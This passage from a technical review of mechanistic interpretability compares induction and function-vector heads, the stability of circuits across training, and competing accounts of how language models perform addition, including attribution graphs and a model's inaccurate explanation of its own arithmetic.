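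Yin and Steinhardt gave attention heads an induction score and a function-vector score in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores. In the other five, the two top groups overlapped by 5–15%. However, the scores were correlated. Heads in the top group on one score typically scored higher on the other than about 90–95% of all heads.

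This correlation can make induction heads look more important than they are. Yin and Steinhardt found that ablating the top induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than ablating random heads. But when they spared any that were also among the top 2% of function-vector heads, accuracy in models above a billion parameters fell only about as much as it did with random ablation. Ablating function-vector heads still reduced accuracy considerably when they spared the top induction heads. In the smallest model, the two kinds of heads mattered about equally, so someone who studied only that model would have been wrong about the larger ones.

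The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads because their score measures a causal effect on few-shot tasks, while the induction score measures attention on random tokens. Using separate tasks for scoring and testing prevents the worst circularity, but we would still expect heads chosen for their effect on some few-shot tasks to matter for others. The comparison also spares heads that score highly on both measures, so it doesn't show which of their two abilities the model uses.

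The loss-based measure gave a different result. In models above 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads affected it more than ablating function-vector heads did, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Much of the original inference therefore still holds. Induction heads recur in many models, form at about the same time as the jump in in-context learning, and contribute to the kind of in-context learning that Olsson and colleagues measured. In small attention-only models, they account for most of it. The ablations do not support the further claim that induction heads are the main mechanism of few-shot learning in larger models, and it is still uncertain whether they account for most of the loss-based measure in those models.

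Induction heads may also matter for how few-shot learning develops. In the Pythia models, they appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens, and few-shot accuracy began to rise at about that time. Function-vector heads appeared only around step 16,000. Many of them had high induction scores earlier in training that later fell, while no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Testing this would require removing induction heads during training, because ablating them in a finished model cannot show whether they were needed earlier for function-vector heads to form.

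### The same algorithm with different heads

If heads can change function during training, a circuit found in a model might not describe that model after further training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues studied this in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) by searching for circuits at many points during the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than, subject-verb agreement and one about gendered pronouns.

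Individual heads did change roles during training, though performance on the tasks stayed roughly the same. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 began to move names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Head 5.9, the model's main head for continuing sequences such as "Thursday, Friday", lost this function late in training, just as head 11.0 was taking it over. These changes are unlikely to be the search noise described in the previous section, because Tigges and colleagues scored what each head does as well as whether a search includes it.

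To find out whether the IOI algorithm also changed, they identified the relevant heads anew at each point and measured how much each step of the algorithm still depended on them:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect of ablating the named heads}}{\text{effect of ablating everything that could affect the same step}}.$$

For example, if blocking the S-Inhibition Heads' influence on the Name Movers lowers the logit difference by 1.2, and blocking all earlier influences on the Name Movers lowers it by 2, the share is 60%. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. They stayed fairly stable after the circuit had formed and were also high in the larger models. This is good evidence that the main steps persist, but when the share is 50%, routes that the algorithm does not describe could account for the other half.

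One difference was that the 160-million-parameter model, unlike the larger ones, did not use Duplicate Token Heads. All the models had heads that lower the score of names the model is already likely to predict, but in Pythia these heads help by suppressing "John", whereas the corresponding heads in GPT-2 small suppress "Mary". Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.9 between model size and average circuit size, depending on the task.

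All these models belong to one family and had the same training data, which could explain why different sizes learned a task after similar numbers of tokens. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. The four tasks are simple enough for small models, so they provide little evidence about abilities that only large models have.

### Counting the heads that carry the answer

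He and colleagues compared models more exactly, at least for one step of IOI. As they did for their certificates, they swapped heads at the last position and counted how often the answer switched. They tested GPT-2 small and five models of the same architecture that were trained with one recipe and differed from each other only in their random seeds. For each model, they tried every combination of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts. They also tested each of the 144 heads alone and every pair of them.

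| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Heads needed for over 90% | Smallest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 8.6, 10.0 |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 8.7, 9.0 |

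All six models prefer the right name on at least about 99% of prompts. Any threshold between about 48% and 90% gives three heads for GPT-2 small and two for each of the others. OpenAI trained GPT-2 small separately, so something other than the random seed could have caused this difference.

The five models that differ only in seed all need the same number of heads at 90%. At 95%, three need two heads and the other two need three. This difference partly reflects where the threshold falls, because the models' best pairs range from 90.5% to 97.5%. In one model, the count at 95% went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while its accuracy hardly changed. The positions of the heads are more consistent. Each of the five models has exactly one sufficient pair, with one head in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10.

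The number of heads a model needs can also differ between models from the same developer, and it does not always grow with model size. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters all name countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy. Using the certificates described earlier, He and colleagues showed that the 1.5-billion-parameter model needs exactly two heads at the 90% threshold, while the other two each need exactly three.

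The number of heads is not enough to determine whether two models use the same algorithm. One model may use two heads for a task that another divides among three, and models with equal counts may use different algorithms. The swaps identify heads that can carry the answer at the last position, but not how earlier parts of the model computed it.

### One task, two algorithms

A mechanism may also appear universal because researchers interpret every model in the same way. Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Five objects have 120 possible rearrangements, so the network chooses among 120 answers. The rearrangements form a mathematical group, and combining them is the group's multiplication.

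They proposed that the networks use representations, which assign a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each rearrangement $a$ so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining rearrangements:

1. Turn the inputs $a$ and $b$ into the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. Multiply them, which gives $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$.
3. Give each candidate answer $c$ the logit $\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$, where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$ and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The logit is largest when $c = ab$.

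The clock algorithm for modular addition is a special case, with rotations as the matrices.

In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. One records whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. The other, called the standard representation, gives each candidate answer a logit equal to the number of objects it puts in the right place, minus one. The right answer places all five objects correctly and gets 4, while an answer with two objects exchanged gets 2. By this analysis, networks trained with other random seeds used the same algorithm but differed in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order. The researchers took this as support for weak universality but not for strong universality.

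Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same architecture and task but reached a different conclusion. They found that almost every neuron's input took only a few values, each shared by a set of rearrangements called a coset. For example, all the rearrangements that put object 5 in place 1 form a coset.

A neuron can test for this set without multiplying matrices. Suppose $b$, which comes first, moves object 5 to place $k$, and $a$ then moves whatever is in place $j$ to place 1. In an example from the paper, the neuron receives $6-2j$ from $a$ and $2k-6$ from $b$, so its output is

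$$\max\big(0,\ (6-2j)+(2k-6)\big) = \max\big(0,\ 2(k-j)\big).$$

If object 5 ends up in place 1, then $k=j$ and the neuron is silent. It is also silent when $k<j$, but then a second neuron with the opposite signs is active, so both are silent only when object 5 ends up in place 1. Similar tests for all 25 combinations of object and place are enough to identify the answer.

Much of the evidence fits both accounts. If the network scores a candidate by how many of these tests it agrees with, the logit is the number of objects in the right place. This differs from the standard representation's logit only by a constant, so the highest-scoring answer is the same. The embeddings also fit both accounts, because a number that depends only on $j$ is a weighted sum of entries in the matrices. The accounts differ on what the neurons do between the embeddings and the logits. Stander and colleagues have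 direct evidence about this because they examined each neuron's input before the nonlinear step. The representations may still be a useful description at a coarser level, though.

Training more networks would not have resolved this, because the same tests would have been just as ambiguous on each of them.

### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two models share an algorithm without first identifying it. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Since nobody can list all these networks, they generate variants of each model by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. These variants should still run the original model's algorithm.

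Their test, called Congruity, then compares internal states:

1. Generate variants of models 1 and 2.
2. Check whether model 1's internal states are at least as similar to those of its own variant as to those of model 2. Similarity here means how well a linear map can turn one model's states into the other's. Score 1 for yes and 0 for no.
3. Do the same for model 2, and add the two scores.
4. Repeat this $n$ times. If the total is $s$, the result is

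$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

If the models share an algorithm, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time. With 100 repetitions there are 200 comparisons, and congruity is 0.9 if the model's own variant is closer in 110 of them and 0.1 if it is closer in 190. A high value can also be misleading. If one model is always closer to its own variant and the other never is, $s/n$ is 1 and congruity is perfect, although the two comparisons disagree.

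Sun and Toneva first tested the method on networks with known algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity was high for networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, and was only 0.01 between sorting and counting. The networks for each algorithm had different architectures and weights, so their high congruity was not merely due to their being near-copies.

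For IOI, average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. Earlier studies also found similar circuits within each family but differences between them. However, models in one family also share much of their architecture and training, which could make their internal states similar whatever algorithm they use. A stronger test would include two language models from one family that are known to solve a task differently.

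The method requires knowing which components can safely change, but it does not require an interpretation. For IOI, Sun and Toneva took this knowledge from circuits other researchers had found, so an incomplete circuit could affect the result. They conclude that interpreting the Pythia model with 160 million parameters would be enough to interpret the one with 2.8 billion. This may be right for the main steps of IOI, but someone who studied only the smaller model would miss the Duplicate Token Heads that Tigges and colleagues found in the larger one.

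## A disputed case: how language models add numbers

Language models trained on ordinary text can add short numbers without writing out any steps. GPT-J, an open model from 2021, correctly answers 80.5% of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and Llama 3.1 8B answers 98.0%. Three teams have proposed mechanisms for this regularity, which seem at first to conflict. One team proposes that the model applies many narrow rules, and another that it rotates points around circles. The third traced separate paths for the rough size of the answer and its final digit.

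Addition is easier to study than most tasks because researchers can run every sum and record exactly when a neuron or feature is active, instead of guessing its role from a few passages of text. If the methods described so far can single out one mechanism in a language model, we would expect them to do so for addition.

### Many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave the models problems such as "226 − 68 =" and patched in internal values from other problems to find which parts of the model affect the answer. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLP blocks do most of the remaining computation. From layer 16 onwards, a linear classifier could read the right answer from the state at the last position.

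The circuit made of these parts had a faithfulness of 0.96. This score is based on the right answer's logit as a fraction of the highest logit, so it doesn't measure the share of problems the circuit gets right. For example, if the right number has a logit of 24 and a wrong one has 25, the fraction is 0.96 even though the circuit's answer is wrong.

Within the middle and late MLP blocks, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness. Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One neuron in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a property of one operand, such as being even, and often pass this information to later layers instead of promoting an answer. The model produces an answer such as 158 by combining many small increases to its logit, since no single rule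 is enough. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

The researchers assigned a neuron to a rule if the problems that most strongly activated the neuron overlapped enough with the problems that fit the rule. They could assign 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator this way. They wrote the list of rules after looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that it reflects human ideas about what a rule is.

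The ablations are stronger evidence. Disabling all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it applies to by an average of 29 percentage points, from a starting accuracy of 95%, and usually had less effect on other problems. The model could still solve many of the problems the rule applies to, as we would expect if several rules support each answer. Nikankin and colleagues therefore also disabled neurons from all the rules that apply to a given problem. This lowered accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons from other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 neurons per layer from the applicable rules was enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

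The account explains the model's errors less well. The problems Llama got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right, and together those neurons gave the right answer only slightly less support.

### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how a model represents numbers. They ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and looked for patterns that repeat at regular intervals. Patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out. They added a period of 100, partly because our number system has base 10, and a component that grows in a straight line with the number. They call the resulting shape a generalised helix:

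$$h_a \approx C\,\Big(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\Big)^{\top},$$

where $h_a$ is the internal state for the number $a$ and $C$ is a matrix fitted to the recorded states. Nine numbers thus stand in for a state with 4,096 entries.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the model adds by combining angles, as in the clock algorithm for modular addition. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

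| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Combined angle | What it implies about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | it is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | it is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | it ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | it is 95 or 195 |

The straight-line component can then distinguish 95 from 195. As in modular addition, using several circles makes errors less likely, because neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the circle with period 100 but 36° apart on the one with period 10.

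To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers ran the model on a sum with a different first number, then replaced its internal state for that number with the state for the original number. At the layer where this had the largest effect, it raised the logit of the original answer by 8.34. Inserting only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the state's top nine principal components and 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms as the helix. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

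Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the helices through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, carry the helices for the two numbers to the last position. MLP blocks 14–18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and blocks 19–27 convert this into logits. The evidence for this division is that the helix for the sum fits the outputs of blocks 14–18 increasingly well, and that these blocks act mainly through later blocks. They also fitted the inputs of the most important 1% of neurons with cosines of $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. With all other neurons ablated, the fitted inputs gave about 75% of the performance of the real inputs.

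They could not isolate how blocks 14–18 combine the two helices. They suspect that the blocks multiply cosines and sines, as in the clock algorithm, but this central step is still a conjecture. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models they tested, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and they think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm.

The helix does help explain GPT-J's errors. When the model answers with a wrong number, that number is 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time. Suppose the right answer is 95, and each candidate's score is the sum of the cosines of its angular distances from 95 on the four circles. Then 95 scores 4, 85 and 105 score 3.81, and 94 and 96 score only 1.12. GPT-J's actual scoring is more complicated, but its logits also tend to repeat every 10 numbers. Forgetting to carry would also make an answer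 10 too low, but such errors were not significantly more common in sums that require a carry.

### How an attribution graph works

The third account comes from two companion papers by researchers at Anthropic. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a method for tracing how a model handles a single prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. The method works on a replacement model, in which sparse features take the place of the MLP neurons:

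1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. An SAE rewrites an internal state, whereas a transcoder predicts the output of an MLP block from its input. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted outputs of that layer's MLP block and all later ones.
2. Adapt the replacement model to one prompt. Fix the attention weights and normalisation at the original model's values, and add an error term to each prediction so that it equals the real MLP output.
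3. Draw the attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. Its edges show how much each node contributes to another.
4. Prune the graph, group similar features by hand, and test the result by changing those features in the original model.

In symbols, the transcoder computes

$$a^{\ell} = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'\le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'},$$

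where $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ the feature activations, $\hat y^\ell$ the predicted MLP output, and $\sigma$ sets activations below a threshold to zero. The error term is $y^\ell - \hat y^\ell$, where $y^\ell$ is the real output. With attention and normalisation fixed, the effect of feature $s$ on the input of feature $t$ is simply

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

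and the incoming edges of a feature add up to its input.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. They then calculate a node's influence by adding up the strengths of all paths from it to the output. For example, if a feature directly supplies 10% of the input to the output node, and half the input to another feature that supplies 40%, its influence is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. Keeping only the most influential nodes typically removes about nine in ten nodes and about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains.

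The error terms guarantee that the adapted replacement model gives the same output as the original, so the match is not evidence for the graph. The errors are substantial. For Haiku, the largest transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. Without error terms, the replacement for a smaller 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only half the test prompts. An error term has no incoming edges, so the researcher can't trace where its contribution came from.

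Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these. The graphs also take the attention weights as given, so they don't explain why a head attends to some tokens rather than others. For the sentence about Mary and John, a graph would probably show information passing from "Mary" to the output but not why the model attends to "Mary" rather than "John". This omission matters less for addition if, as in the other two accounts, the heads mainly deliver the numbers and the MLP blocks combine them.

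### Rough size and last digit

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph contains two main kinds of path:

- **Rough size.** Features for numbers near 36 and near 59 activate a feature for adding two such numbers. This activates a feature for sums near 92.
- **Last digit.** Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for adding a 6 and a 9. This activates features for sums ending in 5.

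Together, the paths determine the answer. For example, if the rough size is between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the sum must be 95. The model does not need to carry a 1, because the rough size determines the tens digit.

Ameisen and colleagues call the features in the middle of each path lookup-table features, because each one covers particular pairs of inputs. They also give a reason why the model needs this step. Before the threshold, a feature that reads the two numbers separately has an input of the form $u(x) + v(y)$, and

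$$\big[u(1)+v(4)\big] + \big[u(2)+v(3)\big] = \big[u(1)+v(3)\big] + \big[u(2)+v(4)\big].$$

If both terms on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too. With a threshold of zero, a feature that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Therefore, no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step, and the model needs features for particular combinations first.

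The researchers tested the graph by reversing the sign of the activity in a group of Haiku's features. Doing this to the features for a final 6 suppressed the rest of the last-digit path but left the features for the rough size mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The final 8 looks as if the model had added 9 and 9. But reversing the features for a final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that adding 6 and 6 would suggest, so the exact digits are hard to interpret. The tens digit stayed the same in both cases, which supports the claim that the paths are largely separate.

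A graph for one sum is weak evidence about addition in general. Ameisen and colleagues therefore recorded the features' activity on all 10,000 sums and calculated connection strengths that do not depend on the prompt:

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t} d_s^{\,\ell},\ e_t \Big\rangle,$$

where $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is what feature $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, $e_t$ is the direction that feature $t$ reads, and $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are their layers. Many of these strengths are meaningless, because two features can have a strong connection but never be active together. When the researchers kept only features active on at least ten of the sums, most connections made sense. For example, the features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8 both feed features for answers ending in 5. This suggests that other sums use the same arrangement. It is weaker evidence than an intervention, though, because $V$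 describes the replacement model and omits connections through attention heads.

The lookup feature for 6 + 9 is also active outside written sums, such as when the model has to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 was published in 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the final digits to be added are 9 and 6. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature therefore seems to represent the addition itself and not just the format of an arithmetic problem.

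### The model's own explanation

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59 and then how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the graph shows a different one. When they traced the answer within this conversation, they found the same features as before.

The explanation is partly right, since the last-digit path does combine 6 and 9. But the graph has no step that carries a 1, and it has a path for the sum's rough size that the explanation omits. Someone relying on the explanation would have looked for a carry variable and missed the rough-size path. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training data, while its way of adding developed separately as training adjusted the weights.

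This is a single exchange, and the part of the computation that the graph leaves out could in principle include a carry. But the other evidence doesn't support a carry either. GPT-J's errors do not look like failures to carry, and the carry direction that a flexible search found in Llama 3.1 8B was probably spurious.

### Where the accounts conflict

The narrow rules and the parallel paths are largely compatible. Ameisen and colleagues found similar rules in Haiku and mainly add an account of how the rules feed into one another. They describe this as going from a bag of heuristics to a "graph of heuristics". The two teams studied different models, so their agreement suggests that the mechanism recurs but does not confirm the connections between rules in Llama or GPT-J.

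A rule and a helix can also describe the same neuron. Suppose a neuron is active when

$$\cos\frac{2\pi(s-5)}{10} > 0.9,$$

where $s$ is the sum. For sums ending in 5 the cosine is 1, and for sums ending in 4 or 6 it is only 0.81, so the neuron follows the rule "the sum ends in 5". Similarly, a neuron that is active when $\cos(2\pi(s-95)/100)$ exceeds 0.95 picks out sums from 90 to 100, as well as those from 190 upwards. Nikankin and colleagues would list these as two rules, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say that the neurons read two circles of the helix.

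The fitted cosines lose about a quarter of the neurons' performance, and Ameisen and colleagues found features that don't fit the circles, such as one for numbers beginning with 95. These results are evidence against the helix as a full description, but not against the model using it to add.

The accounts do conflict on whether the model forms one representation of the sum before choosing an answer. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, the late MLP blocks read the answer from a single helix. Nikankin and colleagues instead describe many largely independent rules, each adding a little support, and no single algorithm. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so their choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement. But Nikankin and colleagues worked mainly on Llama 3 8B and Kantamneni and Tegmark mainly on GPT-J, and the helix for the sum is least convincing in Llama. Each team's account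 may therefore be most accurate for the model it studied most.

It is also unclear how the model gets from two numbers to their sum. The lookup features could be the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark were unable to isolate. The helix would then describe the model's representation of numbers, and the lookup tables would describe how the model transforms that representation. If the model multiplies cosines instead, lookup tables would be the wrong description of this step, at least for GPT-J.

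### Experiments that could separate them

GPT-J is the obvious model to test, since its weights are public and two of the teams have already studied it. A researcher could run an interchange intervention at the last position after block 18, with 36 + 59 as the base and 41 + 42 as the source, copying only the circles of period 2, 5 and 10 from the source into the base. If the later blocks use a shared helix, the answer should change from 95 to 93, which is close to 95 but has the same last digit as 83. If they mostly use the two original numbers, the answer should stay at 95. Replacing too much of the state would give 83. The helix is fitted to recorded states rather than trained to make swaps succeed, so a positive result would be more convincing than one from a flexible alignment map.

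To distinguish lookup tables from multiplication, a researcher could find the neurons in blocks 14–18 that matter most for sums like 16 + 29 and disable them on new sums. If they form a lookup table for the last digits 6 and 9, disabling them should affect 36 + 59 but have little effect on 37 + 58, which also equals 95. If they help to multiply cosines, disabling them should affect sums with many different pairs of last digits. The result could fall between these predictions, because a group of neurons that each cover a few digits can also approximate a multiplication.

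Another option is to train a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-J and check whether lookup features appear in the blocks that seem to build the helix. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 5 million features on Gemma 2 9B, a somewhat larger model, would take about 3,800 hours on one H100 processor.

None of the three accounts covers a model released after October 2024. Barez and colleagues mention a 2026 study of integer addition by Quirke and colleagues, but they list it among work on toy models. The three accounts may not even hold for all models of the same age. In GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3, a two-digit number is one token, whereas in Gemma 2 each digit is a separate token, so the model has to combine the digits before it can represent 36 as a point on a helix.
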